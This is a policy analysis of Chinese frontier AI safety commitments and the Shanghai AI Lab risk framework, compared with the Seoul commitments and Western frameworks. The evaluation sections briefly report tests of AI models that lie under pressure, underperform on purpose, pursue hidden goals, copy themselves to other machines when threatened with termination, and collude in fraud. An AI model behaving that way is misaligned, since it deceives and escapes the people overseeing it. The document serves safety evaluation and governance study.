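# Chinese frontier AI safety commitments and risk management frameworks through 2025

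## Voluntary safety promises and China's place in them in 2024

Frontier AI safety commitments are voluntary promises by companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The companies promise to look for severe risks in those models, such as help with biological weapons, and to act on what they find. Western developers began publishing such promises in 2023. China's two main documents came later. Seventeen companies signed a set of domestic commitments in December 2024. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, published a framework for managing severe risks. By then China had binding rules for AI services, but they dealt mostly with other problems.

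### What a frontier safety framework contains

Most of these promises take the form of a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results would trigger action, and what it would then do. The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 by the research non-profit METR, then called ARC Evals. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, adopted the first company policy that same month, and OpenAI followed later that year.

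A framework begins with a short list of risks. According to *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, frameworks suit risks that a model increases beyond what existing tools such as search engines already do. There should also be a credible way for the model to cause very large harm that is sudden or hard to reverse. Developers mostly name the same few risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers the twelve policies published by December 2025, in which the most common risks are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Some developers add models that copy themselves across servers or deceive their developers. Cohere and Nvidia differ most from the others, since both also include unlawful discrimination.

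The policies also cover testing and which results count as alarming. A capability threshold is an ability that a model must not have without extra safeguards. In 2025, Anthropic's policy set one at the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses two levels. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A test that isn't thorough will understate what a model can do, so seven of the twelve policies also include a commitment to draw out its full abilities.

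Crossing a threshold triggers safeguards, which is why people in the field speak of if-then commitments. METR's original illustration was a model that could help someone build a bioweapon. Its developer would have to make sure that no user could get such help, and that nobody could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If users could still get the help, the developer would have to keep the model out of use, even inside the company. If thieves could still take the weights, it would have to secure them as well as it could and build no further models with that ability until its security improved. (Protection against theft does little for a developer that gives its weights away, as DeepSeek and other Chinese companies do. Such a developer has to rely on what the model itself can and will do.)

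Safeguards still leave some risk, and someone has to judge whether it is low enough to release the model or train it further. The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways to decide. A company can compare the risk with a fixed historical baseline, which is clear but may hold the company back while its rivals continue. Or it can count only the risk its model adds to what is already available, but then the accepted level of danger can gradually rise as everybody's models improve.

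The promise to stop is the hardest to keep. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and for halting development in eight. Even METR's 2023 proposal allowed a developer that thought its rivals' progress unacceptably dangerous to carry on in some circumstances, so long as it told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. In February 2026 Anthropic, which has the oldest framework, dropped its pause commitment altogether but kept its existing safeguards. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, report the company's argument that if it slowed down alone, less responsible developers would take the lead. Anthropic (2026) added that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the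 risk was high.

### What the Seoul commitments require

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, turned this company practice into a shared promise. The British and South Korean governments announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, with 16 signatories. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

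Under the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a signatory must assess the risks of its frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. It must also say how it will keep risks within the thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches them. The companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold.

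The strength of that promise depends on the threshold, which each company sets for itself. The commitments call for input from "trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate, but leave the company to judge whether a model has crossed the threshold. They provide for no inspector or penalty and rely on publicity instead. Signatories promise to assign people and resources to the work, report publicly on how they carry it out, and explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing their models. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but they should still share those details with trusted actors.

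A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, so a Chinese signatory's is the Chinese government. Signing a document sponsored by Britain and Korea therefore did not oblige a Chinese company to open its models to British or Korean testers.

### The Chinese signatories

Zhipu AI, a start-up that develops large language models, was the only Chinese company among the original 16. The hosts emphasised its inclusion. The UK government's press release, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), names Zhipu near the top, ahead of the large American companies. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, contributed a statement on the need to align AI systems with human values.

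*DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that the creators of the commitments approached other Chinese companies before the summit, having realised that the promises would count for less without them. Singer, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, does not name these companies or report why they stayed out, but says that a lack of interest was not necessarily the reason. Chinese officials' habits may be relevant, since he writes that they like to launch a domestic version of an international idea before, or alongside, joining the foreign one. In 2023 China published its own Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement on AI risk from the first summit in the series. The domestic commitments of December 2024 fit the same habit, though that does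 not prove that it kept any company away from Seoul.

Two more Chinese start-ups signed the Seoul commitments the following winter. Four companies were added on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, according to the update log of the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The news service MLex (2025) identified them as MiniMax, 01.AI, Nvidia and the Californian company Magic. MiniMax makes multimodal models and character-based chatbots, and 01.AI, founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, specialises in open-source language models. Three of the 20 signatories were now Chinese. METR's December 2025 survey lists twelve companies with published frameworks, and none of the three Chinese signatories is among them. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent signed only the domestic commitments.

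### Who answers to whom

The domestic commitments came through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance of China (AIIA). The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) manages the alliance, which brings together companies and academic institutions (Elmgren and Guest, 2024, *Chinese AISI Counterparts*). CAICT is an influential think tank that also tests AI models, and it sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The alliance dates from 2017. According to SESEC's *Standardization at China Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA)* (2024), it began under the guidance of four state bodies: the industry ministry, the science ministry, the economic planning commission and the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet.

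The AIIA is an industry body but hardly independent. Researchers at CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, found that the Chinese state sometimes uses it to choose which companies receive subsidies. Singer writes that AIIA working groups under CAICT officials drew up recommendations and a "self-discipline" pledge for the industry in 2019 and 2020, and that these became a foundation for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs an AIIA document is therefore making a voluntary promise to people who may help write future regulations.

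Shanghai AI Lab also has government backing. It exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry and make technical advances, and safety is not its stated focus. Even so, Elmgren and Guest rated it among the most promising Chinese counterparts to the British and American AI safety institutes, partly because of SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions that covers manipulation and help with biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

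Concordia AI is the only organisation in this group outside the state, though it works closely with state institutions. Kwan Yee Ng, who works there, describes it in *AI Policy in China* as a Beijing-based social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. In March 2024 it joined CAICT in a public call for examples of good practice in managing frontier AI risk. Concordia also writes some of the most detailed English-language reporting on Chinese AI safety, including on events it takes part in.

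The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. It presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but it is a network of eight existing institutions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) groups them into universities and research institutes, state-backed laboratories, and government-affiliated think tanks. CAICT and Shanghai AI Lab are both members. The network's relation to the state is less clear. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who promoted the launch, said it had government support. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) found no clear sign that it was a government office, but noted that all its members are subject to state supervision.

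*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) concludes that CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. CnAISDA does not supervise companies. As of June 2025 it did not test models itself, although several members did, and it appeared to have no dedicated staff or budget. The British institute started with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff.

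### The rules already in force

In 2024, Chinese developers were already bound by the Interim Measures for generative AI services of July 2023, which require anyone who offers a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public to register it with the government. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, compares the process to licensing. The developer runs a safety assessment using a bank of test questions. Regulators get access to the model before release to check its performance, and both the provincial and the national cyberspace authorities must approve it. Developers registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total since the measures took effect to 302.

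This goes well beyond the Seoul commitments in one respect, since they don't require developers to show a regulator anything before launch. But the questions concern different dangers. They follow a February 2024 technical document from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, and test for violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, and commercial violations. Singer and colleagues say the main purpose of the 2023 rules is to prevent politically sensitive output. The difference is easy to miss because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese "safety assessment" may therefore have little to do with what a Western developer would test under a frontier safety framework.

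TC260's document at first mentioned "long-term risks", including deception, self-replication and misuse in cyber, biological or chemical domains. The committee removed the reference while turning the document into a national standard. Registration applies when a company offers a service to the public, whereas a frontier safety framework is also supposed to govern training and internal use. A developer could pass every registration test without finding out whether its model would help a novice make a pathogen.

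Chinese official thinking included catastrophic risk from AI. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the country's domestic goals, called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, without specifying which risks it meant. In September TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework that discussed biological and cyber misuse and the loss of human control over AI. The framework was voluntary, and the national AI law that might have turned its concerns into legal duties had no public draft. Any promise to test for such risks, or to hold back a model because of them, therefore had to come from the companies themselves.

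## The industry commitments of December 2024 and their 2025 revision

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed the six promises in the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) of the China AI Industry Alliance (AIIA). Concordia AI called them the strongest collective position Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety, though they lacked binding enforcement. They deal mostly with good corporate practice, and each company decides how strict its practice will be.

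### The six commitments

The first commitment, on organisation, is that a company puts a named leader in charge of AI safety and security, forms a specialist team to assess risks, and manages those risks from development through to deployment. The company also writes down how it will identify and reduce risks, and sets a risk baseline, which is its own safety standard.

The only guidance on that baseline in the English text is that it should be "realistic". The Chinese wording means roughly that it should fit actual needs, without specifying whose. A company could therefore keep the promise by deciding that none of its models may help a novice make a pathogen, or by deciding that passing the government's content tests is enough. The later revision, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), keeps the same Chinese wording.

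The first commitment also covers open-source releases, for which a company must take "appropriate" safety measures. These releases are hard to make safe because a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, and users can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. Testing more thoroughly, keeping the most capable model private, or just attaching a licence that forbids misuse could each count as appropriate.

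Under the second commitment, companies red-team their models before each release or update, with specialists attacking a model to see what harm they can get it to do. For large models, the priorities are general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. A faulty model could hurt people in those fields, but a tester checking whether a model helps with weapons would look elsewhere. The commitment sets no pass mark and no rule for what a company does with a bad result.

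The third and fourth commitments are the most concrete, and an outside auditor could check most of what they cover. Companies promise to watch for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful examples in the training data. They also promise to encrypt operational data, restrict access to it, and stop their models from leaking trade secrets or users' files. For their infrastructure, they promise to monitor hardware and software, run regular simulated break-ins, and keep an incident plan that assigns responsibility and provides for improvements afterwards.

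The fifth commitment is transparency. A company discloses its safety practices, describes its model's capabilities and limitations, and warns the public of potential risks through model documentation, service agreements or other means. It doesn't have to publish test results, so a paragraph in the terms of service might be enough to satisfy the commitment.

The sixth commitment is to research frontier safety. Companies agree to study bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, and in embodied AI such as robots. They also agree to share their findings and try to build AI that helps with society's problems. The phrase "uncontrollable elements" is the closest the 2024 text gets to the loss of human control over AI, and companies only have to study the problem.

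### Who signed

The English list of signatories uses registered names, some of them translated literally. DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest", MiniMax as "Xiyu" and 01.AI as "Zero One Everything". These three and Zhipu AI are the newer language-model start-ups on the list. The large technology companies are Alibaba, its affiliate Ant Group, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the security company 360 and ByteDance, which signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and 4Paradigm belong to an older generation of AI companies. The remaining signatories are China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary.

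Two prominent start-ups are missing from the signatories, StepFun and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. Their absence doesn't prove a lack of concern. StepFun's co-founder Zhu Yibo signed the Shanghai Consensus in July 2025, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). In that statement, Chinese and foreign experts called for red lines on AI behaviour and safety assurances from developers.

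### How the text compares with Seoul

The two sets of promises look most alike on red-teaming, transparency and responsibility inside the company.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | AIIA commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By specialists before release or update, with priority for general abilities and five sectors |
| Responsibility | Assigned roles and sufficient resources | A named leader and a specialist team |
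| Transparency | A published safety framework, plus each model's capabilities, limits and suitable uses | Safety practices, plus each model's capabilities, limits and potential risks |
| Security | Protection of unreleased model weights against outsiders and insiders | Detailed terms on data, software, hardware and incident response |
| Open-source releases | No specific promise | "Appropriate" measures |
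| Severe-risk thresholds | Each company sets, explains and illustrates its own | None, only a general risk baseline |
| If safeguards are not enough | No development or deployment | No promise |

The Chinese commitments overlap with the Seoul text mostly in a single paragraph, where companies affirm existing good practice. The numbered promises on thresholds, which follow that paragraph in AGORA's copy, have almost no Chinese counterpart. A Chinese company could write its baseline as a threshold, with a named danger and a fixed response, but it hasn't promised to.

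The Seoul commitments cover only frontier models, while the AIIA commitments apply to a company's AI models in general. This may be one reason the AIIA text addresses customer data and the use of AI in hospitals, banks and schools, where ordinary models are already used most.

### A model that helps with a biological weapon

Suppose a company tests a new model before release and finds that it can help someone with little training work on a biological weapon, guiding them past steps they could not otherwise complete.

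Under the AIIA commitments, the company might never have run that test. It has to red-team the model, but biological weapons are not among the priorities. Healthcare is a priority, but a test of medical advice would not normally cover growing a pathogen. If the company did run the test, its safety team would compare the result with the baseline. If the baseline covered biological weapons, the company would follow whatever response it had written down beforehand. Otherwise, the team would have no standard to apply. The company would still have to warn the public of potential risks and, if it planned to give the model away, take measures that it considered appropriate. It could train the model to refuse such requests, mention the danger in the documentation, and release the model even if the refusals were easy to get around, without clearly breaking any of the six commitments.

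Before testing a model, a Seoul signatory should decide how much dangerous help from it would be intolerable, and publish that threshold with its reasons. After the test, the company judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and proceeds only if that risk is below the threshold. Filters and monitoring may be enough for a model that runs on the company's own servers. They do little for a model that anyone can download, so the company may have to remove the dangerous knowledge or withhold the weights. If no safeguards bring the risk below the threshold, the company must not deploy the model or develop it further.

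The Seoul signatory could still avoid having to stop by setting its threshold too high for this model to reach. But it would have to do so publicly and in advance, when critics could object. Critics lose that chance if the company never publishes a framework, and METR lists none from Zhipu, MiniMax or 01.AI, which signed both texts and so promised to stop at a threshold they have not made public.

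### Where the commitments came from

The think tank CAICT researched and drafted the commitments and issued them through the AIIA, according to its *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. The signatories Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and 360 were already vice-chairs of the alliance's council by 2019, according to New America's *Translation* (2019), an English version of an earlier AIIA pledge.

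The source of CAICT's ideas is a matter of inference. Singer argues that Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text, citing similar promises, sometimes identical wording, and Chinese officials' habit of launching a domestic version first. He thinks an idea lasts longer in Chinese policy if people can trace it to Chinese roots. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers essay that he co-wrote, also describes the two texts as closely mirroring each other. The Chinese text appeared seven months after Seoul, which fits his argument.

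The shared wording is limited evidence of Seoul's influence, though, because earlier documents contain similar promises. Companies that signed the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) had already promised internal and external red-teaming, including for biological and cyber risks, so CAICT could have taken that idea from there. Other parts of the Chinese commitments resemble the AIIA's draft pledge of May 2019, in which members undertook to assess the risks of their systems, make them more transparent and accept society's supervision. The 2024 signatories likewise accept the oversight of "all stakeholders". CAICT describes its own commitments and the Seoul ones in the same paragraph of its 2026 report but claims no link between them. The Seoul commitments were probably one of the models, and perhaps the main one, but this inference rests on resemblance and timing.

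The reason for leaving out thresholds is even less certain. Singer suggests that red lines could have looked too restrictive when the government wanted AI to boost the economy. The government was also trying to show that it would not overregulate the industry, after its pandemic-era crackdown on technology companies did lasting damage. There is some support for this in the final 2023 rules on generative AI, which Singer and colleagues note were less restrictive than the draft and gave development equal emphasis with safety. But a threshold that a company sets for itself is hardly heavy regulation, and the idea was not taboo in China, since Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, had publicly suggested yellow and red lines for AI in July 2024.

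There may also have been a technical reason for omitting thresholds. CAICT writes that the probability of someone using AI for biochemical weapons is hard to calculate. That is a fair objection to thresholds stated as probabilities, but the Seoul commitments also allow signatories to define thresholds by what a model can do. CAICT's summary of those commitments is odd too, because it mentions a promise to complete specified tests before release but not thresholds. Ignorance of Western practice can't be the whole explanation, since Concordia AI reported that by early 2025 CAICT was referring to OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks when it encouraged signatories to share their risk evaluation methods.

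Singer expects the commitments to foreshadow regulation, because earlier AIIA work did. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) gives a fuller and more cautious account of that precedent. In early 2019 the Cyberspace Administration had the AIIA set up a CAICT-led committee on AI and online content. The committee drafted a self-discipline pledge on recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in a news or video app. Under the pledge, companies would protect user data, respect users' right to choose, and spread a "positive and healthy online culture". By 2020 the AIIA was offering a certificate for news recommendation systems. At the end of 2021, four government bodies signed binding rules that gave users the right to switch recommendations off.

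The pledge and the rules clearly resemble each other, but Sheehan credits the committee with less influence than Singer does. The committee helped the regulator learn about the technology and try out ideas, but the political pressure came from elsewhere. State media had been attacking news apps since 2016, and the rules protect delivery workers because a 2020 magazine article caused a public outcry. The regulator had also requested the 2019 work, whereas CAICT mentions no such request in its account of the 2024 commitments. Shi Lin, the CAICT director who ran the earlier committee, did provide some continuity by taking charge of a new AIIA committee on safety and security governance in 2023. Even so, a single precedent is weak evidence that thresholds or tests for severe risks will become law.

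### The July 2025 revision

CAICT's head, Yu Xiaohui, presented a revised version of the commitments on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Representatives of Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CCID, another think tank under the industry ministry, joined him. This time the commitments were made in the name of the members of CnAISDA, China's network of AI safety institutions, with CAICT in the lead. An official from China's economic planning commission told the same session that the government supported CnAISDA. Concordia AI describes this as the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support.

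The first five commitments stayed the same in substance. The sixth changed most, with companies now also promising to assess how people might abuse AI in "frontier fields" and to prevent such abuse in "high-risk scenarios". In a new seventh commitment, on international cooperation, companies promise to join global discussions of AI safety and share their experience of identifying and reducing risks. They also promise to offer public education and skills training, partly to narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't. The commitment doesn't require them to attend any particular forum or share any particular information.

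The new sixth commitment would make some difference to the company with the dangerous model. Help with a biological weapon is abuse in a high-risk scenario on any natural reading, and a promise to prevent it is stronger than anything in the 2024 text. But CnAISDA defines neither "frontier fields" nor "high-risk scenarios", which is strange because Yu warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials for weapons. The testing priorities in the second commitment are unchanged, and the text still contains no threshold and no promise to hold a model back.

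The revision also removed agents, embodied AI and the phrase about uncontrollable elements from the sixth commitment. The commitments therefore cover misuse better than before, but loss of control less well. The timing was odd, because at the same conference Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Communist Party's Politburo on AI in April, warned that systems in charge of their own training could develop beyond human control.

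It is also unclear whom the revision binds. Companies signed the 2024 text, but CnAISDA has no companies among its members. CAICT said at the launch that it would work with the signatories to put the new version into practice, but in its 2026 report it counts signatures only for the original. The companies that signed in 2024 promised to study agents and robots, but it is uncertain whether they have also promised to prevent misuse in high-risk scenarios.

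## The Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI framework and its tests

Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI wrote version 1.0 of the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, also known as SafeWork-F1, which appeared at the same conference and included the thresholds missing from the industry commitments. It sets out which warning signs should lead a developer to add safeguards and when the developer should stop work on a model. According to Concordia AI, its stated purpose is to be a "guideline for general-purpose AI model developers".

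No company has to follow the framework. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, a commentary from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), says the lab "requires" tests for extreme risks before release. But the lab has no authority over other developers, and they have not promised to follow the framework.

### The AI-45° law

The framework builds on the idea that safety should improve in step with capability, which Zhou Bowen, the lab's director, presented at the 2024 World AI Conference. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024) represents this as a 45-degree line on a graph of safety against capability. Small departures from the line are acceptable, and *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph that adopts the principle, allows short-term fluctuation as long as neither safety nor capability stays ahead for long. The red lines are in the lower right of the graph, where a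 model is very capable but not very safe. The 2024 paper takes its list of red lines from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The red lines are autonomous replication or improvement, power-seeking, help with weapons, cyberattacks, and deception.

This law is only a rule that developers ought to follow, and the same paper finds that capability is far ahead of safety. Compliance with it is also hard to measure, because a 45-degree angle has no meaning until someone decides how much safety corresponds to one unit of capability.

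Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the technical report that accompanied the framework, plots 18 models on graphs of this kind. To put different benchmarks on one scale, the lab subtracts the lowest score among the tested models from each model's score, then divides by the gap between the lowest and highest scores. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, scores ran from 25.2 to 77.8. DeepSeek-R1 scored 69.7, which becomes (69.7 − 25.2) / (77.8 − 25.2), or about 0.85. A model's capability score is an average of these scaled scores, with half the weight on general benchmarks and half on benchmarks for the risk in question.

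The scale therefore only compares the tested models with each other. Adding a stronger model would lower the others' scores, so the graph can't show whether safety has kept up over several years. The safety axis has a different problem, because its score for cyber offence is 1 minus a model's success at hacking tasks. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8b got a perfect safety score because it was too weak to solve any of them. The lab found that more capable models had lower safety scores and suggested an inherent trade-off, but this scoring method would produce that pattern almost automatically.

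### Cyber offence through the six stages

The framework has six stages: risk identification, thresholds, analysis, evaluation, mitigation and governance. Cyber offence is a good example of how they work because the lab set numerical limits for it.

In risk identification, a developer works out which severe risks its model could pose and where they come from. AI45Lab's project website, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, divides these risks into four domains. Misuse comes from malicious outsiders, and loss of control comes from a model's tendency to undermine human control. Accidents come from operators' mistakes or a model's misjudgement, for instance in critical infrastructure. Systemic risks come from a mismatch between the technology and society's institutions. The lab looks at two forms of cyber offence, which is a type of misuse. In "uplift", a model helps a person to attack, and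 in "autonomy", the model carries out the attack itself.

The developer then needs thresholds. A red line marks intolerable risk, and a yellow line is an early-warning indicator that comes before it. For cyber offence, the red line is the ability to cause real-world destruction through cyberattacks. The lab gives no score for this red line because it considers current benchmarks too narrow and unrealistic to measure that ability. The yellow line for uplift is a safety score of 0.6 on the CyBench test, which a model crosses by solving more than 40% of CyBench. The yellow line for autonomy is a safety score of 0.5 on the PACEbench test, which a model crosses by earning more than 50% of the points.

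To analyze a risk, the lab works out how the harm could happen, breaking each scenario into the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. In the uplift scenario, the environment is a computer with hacking tools and unrestricted internet access. The threat source is a moderately skilled attacker who wants to exploit known weaknesses faster. The capability is a mix of security knowledge, coding, reasoning and skill with tools. A model's danger depends on all three, so the same model would be less of a threat without the tools or the internet connection.

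For CyBench, the lab gave each model 40 professional-level puzzles in which the model had to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Each model had one run per puzzle, with up to three guesses and 30 messages. DeepSeek-R1 solved the most puzzles, with 10, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini solved nine each. Nearly all the puzzles that any model solved had taken the fastest human team less than 11 minutes.

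PACEbench, which the lab built, is closer to a real attack. It has 15 scenarios: nine with a single known vulnerability, three with several machines, two with a firewall, and one that requires a complete chain of break-ins. Models had five attempts at each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored highest, with 41.7% of the points, and DeepSeek-R1 was the best openly available model, with 13.3%. A few models got past a badly configured firewall, but none got past a properly configured one or completed the chain.

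Evaluation places the model in one of three zones based on these results. In the green zone, a developer can deploy the model as usual and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, it should strengthen safeguards and control the deployment. In the red zone, it should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. Shanghai AI Lab put all 18 models in the green zone for cyber offence, but some were closer to leaving it than others. On CyBench, DeepSeek-R1 would have had to solve seven more puzzles to leave the green zone. On PACEbench, the chain of break-ins is worth 20% of the points, so completing it would have raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score to 61.7%, well past the green zone's limit.

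A green rating calls only for monitoring. Even so, the lab recommended extra safeguards for models near the yellow line because it could not rule out that frontier models had already crossed it. This finding is much weaker than the one in the report's summary, which says that no model crossed the line.

On governance, the lab wants cybersecurity professionals to help make the final decision on the red line, rather than relying on automated scores alone. The project also recommends periodic retesting. But a developer that adopts the guideline still controls its own releases, much as a company sets its own risk baseline under the AIIA commitments.

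### Results in the other risk areas

The technical report covers seven risk areas, drawn from every domain except accidents.

| Risk area | What the tests looked for | Result, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles and carrying out attacks | All models green |
| Biological and chemical | Fixing laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge and willingness to share it | Yellow not ruled out for most models |
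| Persuasion and manipulation | Changing the opinions of people or other models through dialogue | Most models yellow |
| Deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; underperforming on purpose | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Uncontrolled AI research | Appearing to follow a goal while secretly pursuing another | All models green |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
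| Collusion | Several AI agents committing fraud together | No zone |

The biology results are the most worrying. In one test of 800 cases, the model has to find the planted error that would make a laboratory protocol fail. Human experts scored 38.4%, OpenAI's o4-mini 45.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 44.6%. The other 16 models scored below the experts. On a separate multiple-choice test of troubleshooting, DeepSeek-R1 scored 76.9% and experts scored 79.0%. Troubleshooting skill matters because failed experiments are a large part of what stops an amateur from making a weapon.

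However, these tests don't show that an amateur with one of the models would succeed. The lab acknowledges that the most direct method is an uplift study, which measures how much better people do with a model's help, and that it used automated tests as a substitute. It wanted more detailed threat modelling before drawing a firmer conclusion, which is why the result is worded awkwardly.

The lab tested for uncontrolled AI research by checking whether models pursued hidden goals. Western policies usually use the term for the risk that a model could automate AI research and so speed up progress beyond anyone's control. A model could therefore be excellent at AI research and still get a green rating from the lab, provided it showed no sign of a hidden goal.

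The lab did not assign collusion a zone because it did not think it could judge a systemic risk from a single model's capability. But it found that newer models were gradually getting lower safety scores on collusion, cyber offence and persuasion.

### From a test score to a zone

A yellow rating is better supported than a green one because a model that breaks into a test system has shown that it can, while a model that fails may either lack the ability or have needed more attempts, better tools or a better prompt. The second explanation is hard to rule out for CyBench because the test used a single run and a 30-message limit.

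The choice of models also makes the result for "all 18 models" less reassuring. The lab tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, but not the more powerful Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3, although all three were available before testing ended on 10 July. Several of the models it tested were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The lab tested none of its own models.

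Another problem is that Shanghai AI Lab knew the test scores when it chose the cyber lines, which it proposed "based on our empirical evaluation results". The report does not connect a 40% success rate on CyBench to a particular amount of real-world damage. The lab calls the numbers a preliminary reference and says it did not test malware generation or advanced social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people instead of machines.

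Western frameworks have a similar weakness. *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, a comparison published by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, finds that companies often don't make clear in their frameworks why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the severity or likelihood of harm. The gap is at least easy to see in Shanghai AI Lab's case because the lab gives numbers.

The claim that no model crossed a red line is even weaker, at least for cyber offence, because the lab had no test that could have shown a crossing. It inferred the result from scores on the safe side of the yellow line, which is reasonable if the yellow line is in the right place.

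### The February 2026 update

Liu, Yu and colleagues published version 1.5 of the technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026. It updates five of the seven areas but omits collusion and, more surprisingly, biological and chemical risks, the area where the first report had been least able to reach a conclusion.

The 13 new models represent the Chinese industry better than those in the first report, which included only DeepSeek and Alibaba among Chinese developers. The update covers Alibaba, ByteDance, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu AI, though not DeepSeek, alongside newer Western models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The lab also added 17 more complex scenarios to PACEbench, bringing the total to 32.

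Newer reasoning models were considerably more persuasive than earlier ones. In the deception tests, Liu and colleagues found that models could become dishonest in unrelated areas when only 1–5% of their additional training data was flawed. Agents that build up their own memories and tools as they work sometimes learned unsafe shortcuts or reused unsafe tools, and reminding them to be safe gave only superficial protection. Agents that read and posted on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, did not seem to become less safe as a result. The lab also added a self-replication scenario in which a model faces repeated threats of termination.

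The update pays more attention to mitigation. One method sets an attacking AI against a defending one over several rounds to find and repair weaknesses in a computer system, and it raised the rate of successful repairs. Another trains models to resist manipulation, which reduced shifts in their opinions by up to 62.36% without harming their general abilities. This protects models from being persuaded, which is a different problem from stopping them from persuading people.

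The overview table in the update no longer gives each test a zone, so the two versions can't be compared at a glance. More recently, in August 2026, Concordia AI reported that the risk indices on its own monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

### Comparison with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The closest Western counterparts in 2025 were OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

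| | Shanghai framework | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse, loss of control, accidents, systemic risks | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | The same weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, models that resist control |
| Thresholds | Red-line outcomes and yellow-line warnings | "High" and "Critical" capabilities | Capabilities tied to safety levels | Critical capability levels, with earlier alerts |
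| After a crossing | Yellow: more safeguards, controlled deployment. Red: suspension | Safeguards before release and, at "Critical", during development | Stronger safeguards, or a pause if they are not ready | Mitigation and a review of the remaining risk |
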